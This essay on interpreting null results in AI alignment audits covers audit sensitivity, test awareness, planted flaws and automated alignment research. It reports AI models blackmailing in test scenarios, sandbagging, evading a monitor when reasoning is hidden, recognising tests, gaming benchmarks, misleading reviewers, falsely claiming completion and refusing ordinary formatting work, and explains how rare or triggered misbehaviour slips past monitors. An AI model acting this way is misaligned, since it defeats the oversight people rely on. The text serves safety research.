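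Revenue is a poor guide to individual research decisions because it depends on prices, marketing and competitors as well as on the model. A company that makes a hundred changes between two releases cannot tell from its sales which of them helped, so its researchers still need benchmarks and need to know when those benchmarks are misleading. Carlsmith notes that it is also difficult to train AI systems on results that take months to arrive, because of the delay and because there are few of them.

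Customers can catch some errors that benchmarks miss. If a model has memorised the answers to SWE-benchVerified, programmers who use it on their own code will find it less impressive than its score. But customers reward what they notice and like, so a model that flatters them may sell well, at least for a while. An undiscovered ability to attack computer networks doesn't reduce a model's revenue, and neither does a tendency to misbehave that the model has had no good opportunity to act on. Revenue therefore gives very little evidence, in either field, that a model lacks a particular ability or tendency. It does reflect the alignment failures that users complain about, so the commenter's contrast is overstated for those failures.

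The point about recovering from failure is more important, and it holds even where revenue is a bad measure. In the example of 100 new methods, researchers accepted about 8 real improvements and 4.5 false ones. A company that put all of them into its next model would benefit from the 8, while the others would mostly waste some computing power. If the same figures described methods for preventing a model from causing a catastrophe, a developer relying on one accepted method would have a 36% chance of having no protection. With three methods, the chance that all of them are useless would fall to about 5% (0.36³), provided their errors are independent.

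Researchers in both cases used the same standard of evidence and made the same proportion of mistakes. The capabilities developer could tolerate those mistakes because the successes add up and the failures do little harm. The safety developer would need either a stricter standard or a way to find out which methods were useless before depending on them. So would a developer who relied on a test to show that a model lacked a dangerous capability, so whether developers can recover from a mistaken claim also depends on what they use it for.

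## When finding no misalignment is evidence that there is none

Before relying on a claim that a model has no hidden flaw, a developer needs to know the sensitivity of the test used, which is the probability that it detects a flaw that is present. The developer can then use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, to work out how much a clean result should lower the probability of a flaw.

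Let p be the probability, before an audit, that a model has a hidden flaw. Suppose the audit has sensitivity s and never raises a false alarm. It can come out clean because the model has no flaw, with probability 1 − p, or because the model has one that the audit missed, with probability p(1 − s). After a clean audit, the probability of a flaw is therefore

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

If p, the probability of misalignment before the audit, is 20% and the audit's sensitivity is 60%, finding no misalignment lowers the probability to 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%. If the sensitivity is only 10%, the probability falls to 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the audit.

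| Sensitivity | Flaw after clean audit, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 18% | 0.9% |
| 60% | 29% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 9% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.01% |

False alarms also weaken the evidence from a clean result. If the audit with 60% sensitivity also flags 30% of flawless models, a clean result leaves a 12.5% chance that the model is flawed, instead of 9%. If it flags 60% of flawless models, a clean result provides no evidence, because flawed and flawless models pass equally often.

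If finding some sign would make a hypothesis more likely, failing to find it must make the hypothesis less likely, because the original probability is an average of the two cases. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Econlib, makes this argument in reply to the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The drop in probability may be tiny, though. Fossils form so rarely that a gap in the fossil record is weak evidence that a species never existed.

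The philosopher Elliott Sober measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another. By this measure, a clean result from an audit with 60% sensitivity favours "no flaw" by 2.5 to 1, and one from an audit with 10% sensitivity by only 1.1 to 1. Sober also uses fishing to show how a method of observation can affect what people observe. If small fish can slip through a net, catching only large fish is no evidence that the lake has no small ones.

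Another philosopher, Deborah Mayo, reaches a similar rule without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In her view, passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that it would probably have exposed the claim if the claim were false. This rule is useful in alignment because people who disagree about p may still agree about s. The Redwood reviewer who accepted Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos Preview largely on prior expectations was relying on a low p, and a reader with a higher p would have had little reason to accept them.

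### How many clean trials it takes

Rare misbehavior is easy to miss. If a model misbehaves with probability q in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives q ≈ 3/n, the usual 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehavior after n trials without any.

A hundred clean trials are therefore consistent with a misbehavior rate of up to 3%. Lowering that bound to one in ten million takes thirty million clean trials, and a model at that rate would still misbehave about 100 times in a billion uses.

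Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although it formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, thought it unreasonable to exempt software and asked whether anyone could show that a program met such a standard. They did not consider the standard excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

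They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 perfect hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. For even odds of another billion perfect hours, the observer would first have to see a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. Anyone who is confident after a shorter test must have been nearly as confident before it.

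The developer's record can supply only some of that earlier confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer again starts out ignorant, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. This assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. An AI developer whose last ten models turned out to be safe has the same problem, and also hopes that the next model will be more capable, which would make it less like the earlier ones.

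Further testing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. For one command and control system, increasing total testing time almost twelvefold increased the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

It is easier to run many trials of an AI model than of an aircraft. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, and Anthropic searched 9.2 million transcripts for incidents like the four it already knew about. Making the trials independent and similar to real use is harder than running many of them.

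Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports tests of a model released in 2025, contains a good example. Anthropic gave the model about 52,000 prompts in which it could advance its own goals by doing something harmful. In one scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional company can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice without extended reasoning and never with it. Half the prompts used extended reasoning, so for that half the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about one in 8,700 on the rate of deceptive actions.

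But the prompts were far from independent. Anthropic later described the suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes. If a model behaved identically in every variant of a scenario, Anthropic effectively ran only three trials, and three clean trials rule out only rates above 63%. The real strength of the evidence is somewhere between these extremes.

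### Misbehaving rarely on purpose

A misaligned model might choose to misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security hole into about one in a million of the programs it writes. A test with 52,000 independent prompts would have about a 5% chance of catching it.

Anthropic therefore tested whether models could control their behaviour this precisely. It told each model how many times it would run and that 10% of the runs would be tests. Without using a random number generator, the model had to output a particular word in at least one of the real runs but in none of the tests. A model that could produce the word at any given rate would do best by producing it an average of about 2.6 times across all the runs, and would succeed about 70% of the time. None of the models succeeded when there were more than 1,000 runs, and real use involves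 far more runs than that.

Anthropic found this significantly reassuring. It is good evidence that the models could not misbehave at a very low random rate, although they were following an instruction and might have tried harder for a goal of their own. Instead of acting at random, a model could also wait for an unusual input that testers are unlikely to think of, which requires no sense of probability.

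Researchers can also try to make rare behaviour more common. A language model chooses each token by giving every candidate a score. Anthropic compared the scores from two models and exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

With α = 0 the result is the new model itself, and with α = 1 it differs from the old model by twice as much. When Anthropic amplified the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4, the amplified model remarked more often, and often earlier, that a scenario looked like a test. In principle, the same method could make a rare harmful tendency that appeared between two versions easier to detect, but it would not help with a flaw that both versions shared.

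### Measuring sensitivity with planted flaws

Auditors cannot tell from clean results alone how sensitive their audit is, because a useless audit of a flawed model also finds nothing. They can estimate its sensitivity by planting flaws in models and counting how many the audit finds. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models for this purpose, each with a hidden behaviour that it was trained not to confess. Some of the behaviours are subtle and others obvious.

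Suppose an audit finds 12 of 20 planted flaws. The best estimate of its sensitivity is 60%, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If the probability of a flaw was 20% before the audit, a clean result would lower it to between about 5% and 14%, depending on where in that interval the true sensitivity lies.

Planting more flaws would narrow the interval, but the real flaw might still be harder to find than the planted ones. *AuditBench* found that audits were more successful on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents than on models that had learned it from demonstrations. Audits were harder still when the models were better trained not to confess. Suppose the 12 successes were 9 out of 10 flaws learned from documents and 3 out of 10 learned from demonstrations. If the real flaw resembles those learned from demonstrations, the sensitivity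 is about 30%, and a clean audit leaves about a 15% chance that the model has the flaw. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training might resemble neither kind.

The results also show that a sensitive tool doesn't always make an audit more sensitive. Some tools that did well by themselves did not help an automated investigator find more hidden behaviours. Even if a lie detector catches 90% of lies in a laboratory, an auditor using it still has to ask questions that the model will lie about.

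An easier approach is to instruct an ordinary model to misbehave and see whether anyone notices. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 a normal task and a harmful secret task, and told it to complete both without alerting a monitor. Anthropic set the monitor to flag about 1% of innocent transcripts. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, the model succeeded only 1.5% of the time, because it wrote down what it was doing. When the reasoning was hidden, the model succeeded 43% of the time, so the monitor must have missed at least 43% of the attempts.

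These numbers measure how well the monitor catches a model that misbehaves on request. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that misbehaved without being asked might act differently. For example, it might not write its plans down, in which case the 43% figure could be more relevant.

### Estimating what two audits missed

Auditors who find several problems can estimate how many they missed by having a second team repeat the search. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of the next catch are marked.

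Suppose the first audit finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second audit found half of the first audit's problems. If it also found half of all the problems, there must be about 30 in total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the audits found 25 different problems (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about 5 that nobody has seen.

This works only if the problems that one audit finds are no easier than average for the other. Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons to doubt such an assumption. They discuss computer systems that run several versions of a program, written by different teams, in the hope that the versions won't all fail together. Experiments showed that the versions fail together more often than independence would imply. The teams sometimes make similar mistakes. Some inputs are also harder than others, so even programs by teams with nothing in common tend to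 fail on the same ones.

The estimate can be far too low when some problems are much easier to find than others. Suppose the model has 60 problems, and 10 are so obvious that both audits find them. The first audit also finds 10 of the 50 hard problems, and the second finds 5. If each audit finds its hard problems at random, there is about a 31% chance that none of them overlap. The audits would then find 20 and 15 problems, with 10 in common, as before. The formula would still give an estimate of 5 unseen problems, when there were really 35.

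Problems that neither team can detect don't affect the estimate, so it is best read as a minimum. It is more useful when the teams work in different ways. Two teams that use the same AI model as their investigator may miss many of the same problems, just as studies that share an assumption can all be misleading for the same reason.

### When the model recognises the test

So far sensitivity has depended only on the audit and the kind of flaw. It can also depend on whether the model recognises that somebody is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a flawed model recognises a fraction r of the tests and behaves well in those, the sensitivity falls from s to

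s × (1 − r).

Nobody knows r, but if it is 80%, an audit that would otherwise have 60% sensitivity has only 12%. In the original example, a clean result would then leave an 18% chance of a flaw instead of 9%.

Researchers can count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. In the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. As measures of the models' awareness of being tested, these figures could be too high, because the models often mentioned the possibility and then carried on as if the situation were real, or too low, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the team had no access to its reasoning.

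One response is to discard every transcript in which the model mentions a test and score the rest. This would work if models always mentioned a test when they suspected one. Anthropic had some reason to think that Sonnet 4.5 did not, so it examined the model's internals to check.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better than earlier Claude models on almost every test of alignment, but it also commented much more often on being tested. Apollo Research, which tested it before release, found no strategic deception on tasks where comparison models had deceived up to 12% of the time. Apollo could not rule out that test awareness explained part of the difference.

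Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On prompts designed to reveal misalignment, several of the latents whose activity had increased most seemed to respond to fake, suspicious or fictional material. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of such material. Ten came from sparse autoencoders and four from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and one describing it as real. They suppressed each direction in turn and tested the model again.

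The main test had 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The unaltered model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less. The highest rate of misbehaviour this caused was 8–9% of scenarios, but for most directions the rate was 5% or less, and for several it was zero. Suppressing ten randomly chosen latents produced no misbehaviour, which suggests that the misbehaviour did not come simply from disrupting the model.

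By the 3/n rule, 100 trials without misbehaviour put the rate of misbehaviour below about 3%. On the same scenarios, the altered model misbehaved at almost three times that rate. The 3% limit was correct, but it applied to a model that usually identified the scenarios as tests. The altered model's rate may better indicate how the unaltered model would behave if it treated the scenarios as real.

The measured rate of 8–9% may be too high or too low, depending on what the researchers suppressed. The 14 directions may have represented ethical behaviour as well as test awareness, in which case suppressing them would have made the model behave worse directly, and not only by reducing its awareness of being tested. Anthropic thinks this less likely, because the prompts and latents had no obvious connection with ethics, but cannot rule it out. The researchers also chose the strength of the suppression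 by trial and error. If some awareness remained, the true rate could be higher than 8–9%.

The effect of suppression varied between tests. In the 100 scenarios, it could undo most of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement over its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing every time, and suppression raised its misbehaviour from zero to a few percent. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of those scenarios, so most of the improvement remained. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero under suppression. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more under suppression than the final one did, which suggests that later training did more than improve the model's ability to spot a test.

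Anthropic concluded that test awareness accounts for part, but not all, of the improvement on some tests, and the experiments support this. They also suggest a fairly innocent mechanism, because the altered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios instead of pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to its principles. But test awareness lowers the tests' sensitivity by the same amount whether a model is trying to fool its testers or only being more careful around them.

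In a discussion of *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, one reader argued that awareness could not be the main explanation, because the model could easily meet some of the test situations in ordinary use. The reply was that a scheming model would usually misbehave only very rarely. A test that looks just like ordinary use shows how a model ordinarily behaves, but it provides much less evidence about a model waiting for a rare opportunity, because ordinary use contains few such opportunities.

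### Making tests harder to recognise

Souly and colleagues tried to make their tests more realistic instead of altering the model. They inspected the requests sent by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and built an imitation with the same tools. On ordinary programming tasks, the model that was best at telling the imitation from real sessions was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise, because the models noticed that they were unusually sensitive situations.

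The team therefore separates awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from awareness that comes from the task. Better engineering can reduce the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, but it might do less damage. If a real request to retrain another model looks as much like a test as a simulated one does, the model may behave the same way in both cases. This argument is reasonable as long as the model has no other way to tell them apart. A model with access to a company's real systems could look for details that no simulation would contain.

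An AI model ran the tests, and it could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try again if the model being tested refused or became suspicious. This made the last attempt more likely to be one where the tester detected no suspicion. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the suspicion may sometimes have been harder to see rather than absent, but they expect this effect to be small.

Frequent refusals by Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 also reduced the amount of evidence. A model that openly declines a task can't secretly do it badly, so that conversation provides little evidence about covert sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help with some of the team's real work, formatting the scenario descriptions.

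The result is encouraging, but it is hard to say how encouraging, because without a confirmed case of sabotage the team could not directly estimate how likely its tests were to detect one. Planting saboteurs would give a rough estimate. UK AISI suggests searching harder for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic, which would make the tests more sensitive even if nobody could measure their sensitivity exactly.

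### How later assessments deal with awareness

When Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it again saw many clear signs of test awareness in the suite with the blackmail scenario. It withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour. This was more informative than publishing another nearly perfect score, but it did not answer the question the suite was meant to settle.

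In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Judging by its internal representations, the model also seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects of this awareness on the model's behaviour. This last result is partly a null finding, so its value depends on whether the researchers could have detected a larger effect.

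Anthropic also now looks for unspoken test awareness when it assesses its most capable models. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos's activations for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, then studied what happened when those signs were suppressed.

Critics do not think this is enough. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimates test awareness and that monitors miss reasoning that never appears in the text. It also objects that most of the evaluator models belong to the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The paper argues only that Anthropic is more confident than its methods justify, and does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

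### Whether the difficulty is special to alignment

Drug developers face the same limit on sample size. If 3,000 people take a new drug in a trial and none has a particular serious reaction, the reaction could still affect up to about one person in 1,000. Aviation regulators have also had to approve systems with less proof than they wanted. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

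Null findings are hard to interpret in any field where failures are rare and costly. For drugs and aircraft software, though, more testing under realistic conditions steadily reduces the uncertainty. Patients may behave differently when they know they are in a trial, which is partly why researchers use placebos, but the drug's chemistry stays the same. Aircraft software also runs the same way during an inspection, unless someone has programmed it not to, as Volkswagen did with the emissions controls in its cars. But when an AI model recognises the tests, a million more of them may only confirm that it behaves well when tested.

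Capabilities researchers can have this problem too. Apollo found evidence that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed when it had clues that developers would remove the ability if it scored high. In most capabilities research, though, the developer wants a high score and the model has no apparent reason to underperform.

Alignment researchers therefore have to study how a model interprets a test as well as what it does in one. Even incomplete explanations of a model's internals are particularly useful to them for this. The Sonnet 4.5 experiments did not explain why the model behaved well, but they showed that a score of 0 out of 100 could have been 8 or 9.

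## Whether alignment progress can be scored, and what AI researchers did with the scores

Researchers can use planted flaws to measure how sensitive an audit is. They can also learn which tools help by having auditors examine the same flawed models with different tools. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed making this comparison a standard measure of progress.

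Sam Marks of Anthropic has observed that researchers in other parts of machine learning can say exactly what they are trying to do. Someone who designs reinforcement learning algorithms, for example, wants a higher average reward on standard tasks. But an alignment researcher who has fixed one failure, such as sycophancy, may not be able to say whether that is progress on the general problem. Marks thinks this makes it hard to recruit people and to tell which lines of research deserve more money, and that it leaves a small group of prominent researchers to decide what matters.

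Anthropic had just built AI agents that audit other models. Human auditors can investigate a flawed model only once, because afterwards they know what the flaw is, but an agent can start afresh every time. Marks's colleagues ran their agents many times with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools and training-data search raised the success rate most. Detecting small improvements takes many runs. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one, researchers need about 390 audits with each set of tools.

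Marks's main example is model diffing, comparing a model before and after some training. Researchers usually test a diffing technique by applying it to a few models and judging whether the differences it reports look real. Marks would instead give the technique to an auditing agent and measure whether that agent discovers what changed more often than an agent with only basic tools, such as questioning the model and searching its training data. For example, the agents might have to discover that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned.

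He cautioned that Anthropic had only one good model for open-ended audits, which had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build, so the team had to use it both to develop the agents and to test them. *AuditBench* has since eased this shortage of flawed models. He also warned that a researcher who knows the planted flaw can easily steer an agent towards it by accident, because most of the work in an audit is thinking of the right hypothesis. To guard against tools that work only on planted flaws, Marks suggested testing whether agents could rediscover problems that people had found in released models, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. Those flaws arose naturally, but the test would leave out flaws that nobody has noticed.

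### Marks and Ngo on bad metrics

Richard Ngo replied that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron. He thinks great science produces new concepts, which can't be scored on the same scale as the old ones. In his view, alignment is a serious problem partly because machine learning researchers raise scores without developing deep explanations of how their systems think. Making alignment research more like the rest of machine learning would discourage the explanations it ought to contribute.

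Marks answered that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. By 1945, for example, atomic physicists had shown their understanding by producing far more explosive power per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Ngo said that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to name beforehand the problems it will solve. For example, predicting which puzzles in biology natural selection would explain was about as hard as inventing the theory. He would rather junior researchers be confused and try to understand misalignment than optimise a proxy somebody else designed.

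Ngo and Marks agree on more than Ngo's opening suggests. Marks strongly agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, and he does not want people to invent metrics haphazardly. Ngo accepts that some people should do engineering with known targets, and he thinks a science can be tested objectively by whether it makes powerful new predictions. They still disagree about whether anyone understands alignment well enough to choose a good metric. Marks complains that Ngo has not explained what is wrong with this particular metric.

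That complaint is fair, because Ngo's examples are theories, while Marks wants to score instruments, and people could compare telescopes long before they had a good theory of gravity. A telescope maker can test a new telescope on a printed page across a field. Planting a flaw in a model tests an alignment instrument in the same way, but the test is useful only if the flaws that matter resemble the planted one, and nobody can plant a kind of misalignment that nobody has thought of. Ngo's point about new concepts therefore applies to the choice of flaws, even if it doesn't rule out scoring the instruments.

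### How far planted flaws can be trusted

Two other researchers focused on the planted flaws. One, Fabien Roger, thinks building good flawed models is the hard and important part, and that the auditing agents matter much less. He expects a method to find a given flaw either nearly always or almost never. He is less interested in a tool that raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% than in one that obviously solves a case where existing methods fail. He contrasts this with capabilities research, where many small gains add up and progress on one benchmark usually brings progress on others.

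If Roger is right, running many audits can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a tool always finds six of ten planted flaws and always misses the other four. A thousand audits would put its success rate very close to 60%, but they would still cover only ten flaws. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar flaws it can find would be about 26% to 88%. Marks agreed that building the flawed models is the hard part, but replied that agents are still necessary because they let one researcher repeat the test throughout a project. He also said that he takes intermediate scores more seriously than Roger does.

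Ryan Greenblatt supported the proposal, but his largest concern was that the test models would be unlike the systems he worries about most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can do very well just by provoking them, which he does not expect to work on those systems. A leaderboard built on current models could therefore rank provocation above methods that would be more useful later. Greenblatt also pointed out that a tool might help an AI auditor by compensating for a weakness that people do not have, and would then help human auditors only a little.

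### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Researchers have since had AI agents try to raise models' alignment scores. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that worked on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and receive the model's scores on three to five benchmarks.

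The team measured progress on each benchmark as

closed gap = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%, instead of the ordinary average of 50%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero overall. The team also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

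For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because the gains did not generalise when agents optimised only one.

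Beating an untrained model is a low bar, though, and some gains were modest. In sycophancy experiments that tested which parts of the set-up mattered, the reference scores were only 23% and 29% of the gap.

The team also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to their results.

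The agents' figure was also the highest score among roughly 150 methods, which biases it upwards. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. The test on the unseen benchmark avoids this bias because the team did not use that benchmark to pick the top method.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That score came from Petri audits of the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 had been trying to reduce, so it is weak evidence about other failures.

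The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" from the title. It also changes its explanation of why such work is comparatively safe to automate. The earlier version said that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. The new one attributes this safety to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because fallible humans still choose them. The team did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

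### A weak model teaching a strong one

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose a problem closer to the supervision of superhuman systems. In weak-to-strong supervision, a small model labels training examples for a larger one, and researchers look for ways to make the larger model better than its teacher. The small model stands in for people, and the larger one for a system more capable than they are. The measure of success is

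performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task about which chat responses people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 of it in five days, for about $18,000.

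The methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on programming. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems, and the improvement of half a point was within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap. They suspect their way of reading the larger model's preferences was too crude. The trial is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models, because it tested only one method, applied in one way.

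The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On the programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents could also work out the correct label by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this, and they disqualified the cheating they detected. Some of the shortcuts worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data, so a good result on unfamiliar data does not prove that a method works for the intended reason.

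Computing the ceiling requires correct labels. Wen and colleagues had them because people can already check the tasks, but researchers would not have them for a system whose answers people could not judge. The score can therefore help researchers develop methods on an analogous problem, but they still have to judge how good the analogy is. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are less neat.

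### Why mistakes in AI-written research may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to take over more of these fuzzy judgements, and give several reasons why people may miss the resulting errors. The most important is that developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a batch of research contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they find 50 errors and miss 50. Now suppose training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, leaving 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now find only 9 errors, so the research appears to have improved by 82%, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18%, from 50 to 41. Training has improved the research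 in this example, but it has also made a review that finds no errors much less informative.

AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are especially likely to share errors because they have the same weights and training. AI systems can also write far more papers than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for any human to follow.

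These are mostly predictions, and the errors documented so far are only the ones somebody caught. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Ordinary research tasks seem to produce less outright cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The team notes that its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

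Careless reporting may be the more common problem. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied a benchmark in which 21 of 135 papers written by AI agents had passed an integrity check. They traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only looked for each number somewhere in the files would accept about nine in ten of these. The overall failure rate is less certain, because a second AI judge passed twice as many of the papers it examined.

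A paper can also mislead without containing any identifiable error. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers assigned AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. Yet 78% of their reports passed review by a majority of independent human experts, because each analysis was defensible on its own. To detect the bias, reviewers would have needed to know which other analyses the agent could have chosen.

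### Research that has no score

The agents in these alignment studies could use a score to check whether a method had worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results. They rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

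The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed their own computing problems and began with hypotheses similar to the original authors' early ideas. They did much worse at deciding what a failed experiment meant. One agent had to design a detector to warn of changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. It tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" to conclude this from a few unsuccessful signals.

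The agent treated a weak null result as evidence of absence. An AI reviewer objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the claim. The agent could have designed a stronger test, and it finished with 59% of its budget for model use unspent. The agents generally responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. They were surprised that the agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them for negative results when the evidence went against them. The task may have encouraged this, because the agents had to write a paper and had no option to report that the question remained open.

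Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the organisers were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, so those problems probably do not come from a single model or its software. Stronger models might do better, and the team plans to test some.

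### Whether agents report null findings and run ablations unprompted

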